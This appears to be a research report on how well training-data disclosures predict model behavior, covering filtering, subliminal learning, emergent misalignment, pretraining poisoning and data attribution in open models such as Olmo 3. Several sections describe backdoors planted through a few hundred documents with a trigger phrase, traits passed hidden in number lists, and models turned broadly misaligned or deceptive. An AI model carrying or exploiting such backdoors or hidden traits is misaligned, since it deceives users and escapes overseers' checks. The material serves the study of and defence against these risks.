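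Moonshot's comparison helps show what filters do, but it adds little to a forecast for Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. Anyone who knows that the released model solves 81 percent of the tasks can predict its hacking ability without knowing that Moonshot removed anything. The 90.5 percent figure is more useful for predicting the next model. It suggests that a developer that makes similar cuts but greatly increases post-training should expect hacking ability to rise.

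A record of filtering can help more when a test result is ambiguous. A low score on hazardous questions may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it was trained to refuse, and a clever prompt can get around only the refusal training. Good evidence that the developer removed the relevant documents makes it more likely that the model lacks the knowledge. That evidence needs to include the filter's error rate, since the model would still know a widely repeated fact that the filter missed.

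### Whether disclosure helps misusers

Publishing more about hazardous subjects in training data has a drawback, because a malicious reader could learn from a detailed account of what a developer removed what to add back. Because of this risk, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed, although they released their models and code.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to retrain a model could easily afford to train it somewhat longer, so the main obstacle may be finding good material. Developing the harmless WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous information might well be harder. A list of documents would make that material easier to find. They also say that nobody yet understands well how the effort of collecting such material relates to the harm it could do.

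This concern applies mostly to open-weight models. Outsiders can't freely retrain a model whose weights the company keeps secret, so knowing what its corpus lacks would help them less. They could still give the model the missing text in a prompt, but they would have to find it first, and a broad description of the subject would not show them where it is.

Without disclosure, regulators and researchers can't evaluate a developer's claim that removing certain material made its model safe. They need to know roughly how thorough the removal was. Wei and colleagues chose Evo 2 for BioRiskEval partly because its developers had openly excluded a known category of viruses, and they showed that the exclusion was less effective than it seemed. Outsiders would have had much more trouble discovering this weakness if the developers had kept the exclusion secret.

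Wei and colleagues' findings could also interest someone who wants to misuse a model, because they indicate that a safeguard is weak. The same is true of any detailed report on which subjects a filter missed, which may be more sensitive than a list of what the filter caught. But if weaknesses are kept secret, the people who would fix them or decide against releasing a model won't learn about them either. Computer security researchers face a similar choice, and often tell the developer about a flaw before they tell the public.

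How much harm a disclosure could do depends largely on how detailed it is. Disclosing that a filter for hazardous biology removed 8 percent of a developer's documents gives a misuser almost nothing, since anyone planning to misuse biology already knows the subject is relevant. The filter's error rates and the model's scores with and without it are also fairly safe to publish, and forecasters need them most. The removed documents and the details of the gaps are more dangerous, and most readers have no use for them. A developer could share those in confidence with a body such as AISI, which could check the filter and publish only its overall judgment.

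Even the safer figures carry a small risk, because a published table of hacking scores shows anyone planning misuse which open model to download. But that risk comes from publishing any test results, and developers already publish them routinely to advertise their models. The template's omission of legal but hazardous material is therefore hard to justify on security grounds, at least where only totals by broad subject would be disclosed.

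## Data properties that a description cannot capture

A breakdown of training data by subject would help readers forecast what a model knows, but some data changes a model's behavior in ways that have little to do with the data's subject. Training on lists of numbers generated by a model that loves cats can give another model the same preference. Training on examples of insecure code can make a model hostile or leave it apparently normal, depending on why the user in those examples asked for the code. Researchers can forecast some of these effects, but they usually need the data itself and a model to run on it.

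### Preferences hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model, called the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

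1. The researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these lists, and then ask for its favorite animal.

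In one test, the teacher was a seven-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen2.5, instructed to love wolves. After training on numbers the teacher generated, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9 percent. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behavior this way.

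A developer could accurately describe the student's data as 10,000 lists of three-digit numbers. Publishing the lists would not help a human reader much either, because they look like any other numbers.

### Why the starting model matters

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student began as the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about a single small training step. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by $d$, and that the matrix $J$ records how much each output on the unrelated material changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. Training the student to reduce this difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes its weights by

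$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product $d\cdot\Delta\theta$ is positive when the student's weights move in the same general direction as the teacher's did. It equals a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever material it imitates.

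Suppose a model has only two weights, and training the teacher to favor owls raised its first weight by 0.1. One of the model's number-related outputs rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, imitating that output raises the student's first weight by 0.01 and its second by 0.02. The increase in the first weight moves the student slightly toward favoring owls, although its training data never mentioned them.

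If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference between the two models' outputs is unrelated to the trait, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only one training step, whereas real training takes many. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the reasoning to longer training and uses it to explain how a small network can learn to recognize handwritten digits by copying the meaningless extra outputs that a teacher produces when given random noise.

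Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more concrete explanation for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a particular direction. The student learns a similar shift by imitating the teacher's output. Other models represent cats in a different direction, so training on the same lists usually has little effect on them.

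This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the shift directly to an untrained student and measured how much its preferences changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the preferences that students acquired from numbers. Preferences for the four animals where the shift had no effect did not transfer at all.

### How far the effect reaches

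*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether the teacher and student need to share a starting point. It used small Pythia and OLMo models and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among them, in points |
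|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur without a shared start, but it is much weaker. Merely shuffling the order of the pretraining data reduced the median rise from 35.3 points to 6.0, and no public summary reports that order.

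The effect can also be fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained the wolf student with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and tested it without one, it mentioned wolves in only about 13 percent of answers. The effect disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of training a small add-on, a common fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model after updating all its weights.

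According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier work had shown that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues instead replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. For some models, a table of these frequencies would therefore contain much of the signal, but a reader could not tell from the table that it favored elephants.

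In other cases, the student writes the training text instead of the teacher. This is called on-policy distillation, and training pushes the student's probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. Tang and colleagues passed on a love of bears this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, after removing text that mentioned bears. A trait can also come from the selection of existing data. Hu and colleagues used a published method to pick examples from Tulu 2.5, an ordinary public dataset of better and worse answers, according to how well they agreed with a hidden instruction. Training on these examples made models flattering or misaligned, including models other than the one used to select them. Describing the data as a subset of Tulu 2.5 would be accurate but would not reveal this effect.

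Most of this evidence comes from small models, simple preferences and student models trained only on the teacher's data. It is unclear how far it applies to commercial models, whose developers mix synthetic text with much other data.

### Insecure code and the reason for it

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

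Betley and colleagues also made two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users had a legitimate reason to want vulnerable code, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the original tests. A datasheet might describe all three datasets as Python programming tasks. Even the label "insecure code" would fit both the original dataset, which made models broadly misaligned, and the one with legitimate requests, which apparently did not.

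The usual explanation is that giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user suggests malice, while giving it to a teacher who wants it does not. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. The resulting models were much less misaligned when tested without the instruction, presumably because the instruction had already accounted for the malice in the examples. A reader who saw that instruction in a dataset would probably have predicted more misalignment.

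The stated purpose doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded the test questions to resemble the classroom requests, a GPT-4.1 model trained on the classroom data gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for a GPT-4o model.

Diluting bad training data with ordinary data can hide its effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1 percent of the standard questions. The rate was 31.2 percent when the prompt told them to format their answers as Python. A reader who knew only the proportions would not have known which wording to test, though one who knew that the bad examples were code might have guessed it.

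Training data can cause misalignment without containing any harmful content. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers to questions that expressed unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos", and it became somewhat misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same questions answered with popular tastes did not have this effect.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on incorrect solutions to math problems. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent with the mildest errors to over 60 percent with the most absurd ones.

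Researchers taught a model 12 false versions of recent events in two ways. For one dataset, they generated answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the falsehood was true, including its consequences. They removed the instructions before training. Although both datasets taught the same claims, the one built on a coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2 percent of any of these datasets. The same filter and a language model acting as a judge flagged 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful advice.

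Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the harm comes from a conflict between what the model learns to say and what it still represents as true. The more strongly a fine-tuned model's internal state still favored the true version, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. If they are right, no description of the data alone can fully predict the result, because the same sentence may contradict what one model has learned but agree with what another has learned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also reports that the harmful examples that cause the most misalignment differ from model to model.

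### A few hundred planted documents

A developer may not know about some of the text that affects its model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using three random seeds for each set-up. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, while 100 were not. The number needed hardly changed, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

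For the largest model, the planted documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 percent. If all the model's text had been public, the EU template's 3 percent threshold for naming a dataset would have been 7.8 billion tokens, more than 18,000 times the size of the planted material. The number of planted documents needed stays nearly constant as corpora grow, so their share shrinks.

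A lower threshold would not solve this, because the planted documents would sit inside a large collection of web pages that the developer had already named, and the developer couldn't list them separately without knowing about them. Ordinary tests would probably miss them too, because the models behaved normally unless the phrase appeared.

Making a model produce gibberish is easy and not very dangerous, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the planted examples made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. In another test, where the planted examples made a model switch languages, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for models hundreds of times larger.

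### Text about AI

How the pretraining text portrays AI systems also affects a model's dispositions, and a developer can easily describe this property. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text, and another the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well in one version and badly in the other. These documents made up about 1 percent of the data.

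The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held out the rest to see whether the effect would generalize. The table shows how often each pretrained model chose the misaligned action.

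| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A reader who knew only that 1 percent of the data portrayed AI systems behaving well could have predicted the direction of the largest change. The effect also lasted through post-training on example answers and preference pairs. When the researchers instructed the post-trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training data included the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

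The effect of the bad examples was harder to predict. They raised misalignment slightly on the matching scenarios and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so a reader who expected them to make the finished model worse would have been wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to target in post-training.

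Only one model was trained on each kind of data, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. The good examples also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Still, a gap of 36 points is too large to dismiss as noise, and it suggests that developers should disclose whether they add such documents. The EU template's field for synthetic data covers which models wrote the text, but not whether it was about AI.

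Fiction about villains who aren't AIs may also affect a model's behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified internal features that become more active in emergently misaligned models. A search of a million web documents for text related to those features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A filter for text about AI would miss many of these stories, though the search doesn't show that removing them would prevent misalignment.

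### Running a model over the data

Someone who can run a model over the training data can forecast several of these effects that a description would miss. The best-known method comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring a training example:

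$$\text{score} = v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer in the training data, and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given without further training. The activations $a$ come from the model before that training. If the training answer scores 2.4 along the malice vector and the model's own answer scores 0.9, the difference is 1.5, and training on the example should push the model toward malice. If the two answers are nearly the same, the difference is about zero and the model has little to learn from the example, however malicious the answers are.

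Kowal and colleagues compared the persona vector with influence functions, which estimate how giving one example slightly more weight in training would change the model. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the persona vector and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. To check the scores, they removed the examples that scored highest for malice and retrained the model. The retrained model was substantially less malicious on all four datasets they tried, including insecure code and faulty math.

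Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast, before training, the hidden preferences that a dataset would give a model. They averaged the model's internal state over the training examples, then added that average to its internal state while the model answered questions about its favorite animal, leader or place. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and data that people and language models had screened to remove references to the target.

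| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method forecast the right direction of change for three of the four targets, which is impressive because a keyword search and a language model that read the data both found nothing. The forecast size of the change was sometimes far off, and the forecast for New York was completely wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, which makes the method look better than it would in a real forecast.

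Hu and colleagues' method gives a more readable answer. It searches for the instruction that would make the untrained model most likely to have written the data:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the instruction and $D$ is the dataset. In theory, the teacher's own instruction fits best. On lists of numbers from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the method recovered an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Most other ways of searching for an instruction never did. But it also found the trait in some datasets from which the student learned nothing, so it shows what is in the data better than what a particular student will learn.

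A model's activations look like another promising signal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a "toxic persona" feature becomes more active when as little as 5 percent of the fine-tuning data is incorrect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

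Persona vectors have so far failed most clearly on the two ways of teaching false events. They showed that both datasets were false, but scored them similarly even though one caused more misalignment. The harm did track how much the model still favored the truth after training, but nobody can know that beforehand. Planted documents would also be hard to detect, since a few hundred would barely change an average over a whole corpus.

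Anyone with the data and the starting model could also train a copy and test it. This is more reliable than forecasting the model's behavior, though Wang and colleagues' forecasts were about four to ten times faster. The forecasting methods are most useful for screening many datasets or finding which behavior to test for. Researchers have mostly tried them on small fine-tuning datasets, so it is uncertain how well they would work on a pretraining corpus.

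### Disclosures that would help

A developer could easily state some of these properties in a sentence each, such as that users in a dataset asked for insecure code to teach a class, or what share of documents portray AI systems behaving well. Summaries leave such facts out because nobody asks for them. A few complete examples from each post-training dataset, including the users' requests, would also help, because readers might notice something the developer had not thought to mention.

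A developer may not know about a trait hidden in numbers, so the most useful thing to disclose is which model generated the data. If readers know that the generator tends to flatter people, they can test the new model for flattery. They should worry more if the two models share a starting point, which a model's name doesn't always reveal. The developer should also disclose any instructions it gave the generator, since the cat-loving teachers were ordinary models given a short prompt.

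Disclosure of teacher models should include those that wrote none of the training text. If a developer is asked only which models generated its synthetic data, it could truthfully omit a teacher whose output probabilities guided the student's training, or a model that selected examples from a public dataset.

Even a complete list of teachers would support only a rough forecast. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on where the teachers' own training documents stated the preference. To forecast better, an outsider would need to run the starting model over the data, or have the developer do so and publish the scores. A developer could do this for its post-training data without releasing the examples, but readers would have to trust that it had scored all of them.

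## What models with fully open training data show

When a developer publishes its training data, readers can analyze it themselves instead of trusting the developer's analysis. A few model families come with all their training data, and they show roughly the most that disclosure could achieve. If researchers who can search every document can't forecast a behavior, a summary of those documents is unlikely to help anyone else forecast it. So far, these researchers have explained many behaviors after seeing them but have forecast only a few.

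### What each family publishes

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models that EleutherAI built for research on how models learn. Ai2 followed with *OLMo* (2024), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and Olmo 3. The latest release is the five small models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026). They are meant to update Pythia's approach, since Pythia's largest model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU. The other main families are the Hugging Face models in *SmolLM3* and the Swiss models in *Apertus* (2025). All of them come with training code.

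| Family | Number of weights | Data and its order | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile, in the same order for every size | 154 per model |
| OLMo, first version | 1 and 7 billion | The Dolma corpus, with tools that show what the model saw at each step | More than 500, one every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 2 | 7 to 32 billion | Full data for pretraining and mid-training | Thousands |
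| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Data for every stage, including post-training, and 9 trillion tokens of source text for pretraining | All that Ai2 saved |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Data for all three stages | 1,707 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | Public datasets, with exact proportions for each of three stages | 118 for pretraining |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | Scripts for rebuilding the corpus | Saved throughout pretraining |

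When a developer publishes both the order of the training data and the checkpoints, a researcher can look up the step at which a document entered training and compare the model just before and just after. This works better when checkpoints are close together. According to *SmolLM3 Checkpoints*, Hugging Face published one for every 94.4 billion tokens, so a comparison also reflects the effect of all the other data the model was trained on between the two checkpoints.

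### Counting a phrase in trillions of tokens

Searching a corpus of this size from start to finish for every question would take far too long. An infini-gram index avoids this with a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. In "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list starts with the positions of "cat", "mat", "on" and "sat" and ends with "the cat" and "the mat". All the places where a phrase occurs are next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last:

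$$\text{count} = \text{last} - \text{first} + 1$$

"The" takes up entries 5 and 6, which gives a count of 2. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining list, so for the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, the program needs at most about 43 comparisons to find each end of the range.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this index to a model's answers. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and retrieves the documents that contain them. It ranks these documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favors documents that share the answer's rarer words.

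A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model wrote the phrase because of that document. Some web page probably contains the line "17 times 23 is 391", but a model might give that answer without ever having seen the page. Ai2 therefore says only that the tool shows where a model "may have learned" a sequence of words.

The lack of a match is even weaker evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after someone had renamed the variables. The test used mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 percent if the true source always comes first and 50 percent if it always comes second. OLMoTrace scored higher than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but 29.7 to 45.3 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable interrupts the match.

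A developer can also train a model to rarely reproduce its sources. The Apertus team used a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't memorize whole passages word for word. *Apertus* reports that this effectively prevented verbatim memorization and preserved the model's performance on other tasks. Searching the model's output for long exact matches with its training documents would therefore find few, even though the model learned from those documents.

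### Estimating the influence of one document

Data attribution tries to measure cause. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without a document and see what changed, but nobody can afford to do that for each of a billion documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If $z$ is a training document, $q$ is a test question and $n$ is the number of documents, then removing $z$ should change the loss on $q$ by about

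$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how much the loss on the document would change with a small increase in each weight, and $\nabla L(q)$ does the same for the question. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Suppose a model has only one weight, the two gradients are 3 and 2, the curvature is 4, and there are 1,000 documents. Removing the document should raise the loss on the question by $3 \times 2 / (4 \times 1{,}000) = 0.0015$. If the gradients had opposite signs, removing the document should lower the loss on the question.

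The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true for a large model, and it does not account for the order of the documents. It is also impossible to calculate exactly, because $H$ has 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of $H$ with a combination of much smaller matrices.

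Researchers properly check such estimates by retraining a model on many random subsets of the data and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones, but this is feasible only for small models. For larger models, they usually remove the documents with the highest scores, retrain once, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of documents at random.

### Attribution failures on Olmo 3

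In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tested filtering methods on a dataset where they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
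|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Comparing activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of activations) | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Most of the methods clearly beat chance here, but influence functions, which took the most compute, barely did. Having a language model read the examples worked best.

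On ordinary data, attempts to reduce a behavior by changing the training data almost all failed. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 of its published example answers and studied seven behaviors, such as using bold type, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these, removing the 10 percent of examples that a method identified as responsible had no more effect than removing 10 percent at random. Removing the examples that combined "valid" with words like "feelings", only about 0.2 percent of the total, didn't change how often the model validated feelings. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type either.

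The one clear exception was refusing harmful requests. Removing the training examples linked to refusal reduced refusals, and adding those examples to the training data of a model otherwise trained only on coding problems brought refusals back.

Rosser and Lee suspect that mid-training had already taught the model to act as an assistant, with the accompanying habits, and that nearly any example answers bring this behavior out. Consistent with that, a model fine-tuned only on coding problems also leaned liberal and presented both sides of an issue. A forecaster who saw "programming exercises" in a list of fine-tuning data would probably not have predicted liberal answers. However, the experiment imitated Ai2's training at a smaller scale. About 49 percent of the resulting model's answers were usable as assistant responses, compared with 98 percent for the published model, so the failures may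 be less complete at full scale.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion distinct documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data and used attribution to estimate their influence on four benchmarks. The scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them within each of 576 categories, each combining a topic with a format. The influences on SocialIQA, a test about social situations, had correlations of at most 0.22 with those on the other three benchmarks, which correlated with each other at 0.76 or more.

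They tested this by making the model unlearn documents, training it further to undo what it had learned from them. Unlearning the high-scoring documents reduced accuracy on SocialIQA by 1.60 percentage points more than unlearning random documents on the same topics. The difference was about 0.2 points for two sets of MMLU questions. On a science reasoning test, accuracy was slightly higher after unlearning the high-scoring documents than after unlearning the random ones. So the method identified influential text for one ability out of four, and the effect was small.

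The study took about 37,000 hours of processor time, which would cost about $74,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for a somewhat older chip. The most helpful category for SocialIQA was literature in the form of customer support, which a reader would be unlikely to pick out from a list of sources.

### Problems found by reading the data

Auditing a corpus can reveal problems before anyone tests a model. In 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, a public list of 400 million captioned images from the web, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched its much larger successor, LAION-5B, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. He identified 3,226 entries as suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published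 a cleaned version. Fewer than one in a million entries were suspected, so a description of the dataset by category would not have revealed them.

For "What's In My Big Data?" (2023), Yanai Elazar and colleagues built tools for counting and searching text and ran them on ten corpora, including C4, the Pile and RedPajama. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, and several of the corpora contained questions from well-known benchmarks.

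These audits found what was in the data but provided less evidence about behavior. Thiel's search gave strong reason to worry about what an image generator might produce, but did not estimate how often it would produce it. Reading the data seems most useful when the content itself is the problem or when it directly affects behavior, as leaked test questions do.

### Forecasts from preference data

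The most successful forecast of dispositions comes from Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They used Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They ran a model over both answers in each pair and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For each group of related features, they calculated

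$$\Delta = E_{\text{inside}}[u] - E_{\text{outside}}[u]$$

where $u$ measures how much more often the features appear in the preferred answer than in the rejected one, and "inside" refers to one cluster of similar examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among requests for crime stories a refusal feature appears in 20 percent of preferred answers and 60 percent of rejected ones. There $u$ averages −0.4. If it averages zero elsewhere, $\Delta$ is −0.4, and the forecast is that training will make the model refuse such requests less often.

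They then trained the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on the data and measured how its answers changed. For features across the whole dataset, the forecasts matched the changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, the $R^2$ was 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, so the training signal was weak.

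The method pointed to a loss of safety because many preferred answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and the trained model did refuse less often. It also found behavior that testers would probably not have thought to check. Ai2 (2026) reports that one cluster consisted of requests for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and that preference training made the model more willing to write them.

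The researchers' own expectations were less reliable. Goodfire, which did the study and sells the tool, reports in *Predictive Data Debugging* that they expected flattery to increase overall, but their tests showed almost no change. It increased only in a few contexts, such as replies to nonsensical theories of physics.

An $R^2$ of 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Like the correlation for political stances, it measures agreement within one model, and the test prompts came from the same dataset. Different preference datasets tend to favor similar answers, such as longer and better formatted ones, so another dataset might also have given a fairly good forecast.

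In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels forecast which values Olmo 3 would express more or less strongly after preference training. Their forecasts used only the data and the model before training, and had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. But most of the change came from the model refusing less, so the method may have detected little else. *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer write-up, covers more models and calls the results "somewhat inconclusive".

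One incorrect forecast in that write-up was that a dataset meant to teach harmlessness would make the model safer, since the dataset's preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. The model became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what the model would have said by itself. A reader therefore needs to know how the model behaved before training as well as what the data rewards.

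Wang and colleagues also forecast how often a model would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning on code. For insecure code, they forecast a rise from 40.75 to 44.85 percent, and the actual figure was 45.40 percent. For secure code, they forecast 45.05 percent, and the actual figure was 47.85 percent. These forecasts were close, but as with their forecasts of favorite animals, they tried several settings and reported the one that worked best.

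### Forecasts and explanations compared

Most other work with open data starts from a behavior and looks for its cause. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* took prompts that OLMo 2 answered differently before and after preference training and searched for the training examples responsible. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* describes how Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues used Olmo to investigate why a model's stated cutoff date often doesn't match how current its information is on particular subjects. The cutoff date is one of the few items in a public summary of training data that help forecast a model's behavior, and this mismatch makes it weaker evidence.

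The table sorts the main cases by whether the researchers used the data to calculate a forecast or started from the observed behavior.

| Case | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General changes in Llama's answers after preference training | Forecast | Close match, on prompts from the same dataset |
| Changes tied to particular prompts | Forecast | Moderate match |
| Changes in Olmo 3's values | Forecast | Good match, mostly reflecting fewer refusals |
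| Favorite animal, leader or place | Forecast | Right direction for three of four, with the best setting chosen afterwards |
| Olmo 3 affirming a user's delusions | Explanation | Traced to answers that complied instead of refusing |
| OLMo 2 answering some prompts differently | Explanation | Traced to preference examples |
| Olmo 3's social reasoning | Explanation | Partly confirmed by unlearning |
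| Mismatched cutoff dates | Explanation | Traced using open training data |

The studies of facts, arithmetic and gender bias in OLMo and Pythia also mostly explain behavior after the fact, since the researchers tested finished models and then looked for a pattern in the corpus. Experiments such as DataDecide did forecast how larger models would rank, but by training small models on the data rather than by reading it. In Olmicro, a trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points, but all five used the same recipe, so the forecast was based on model size.

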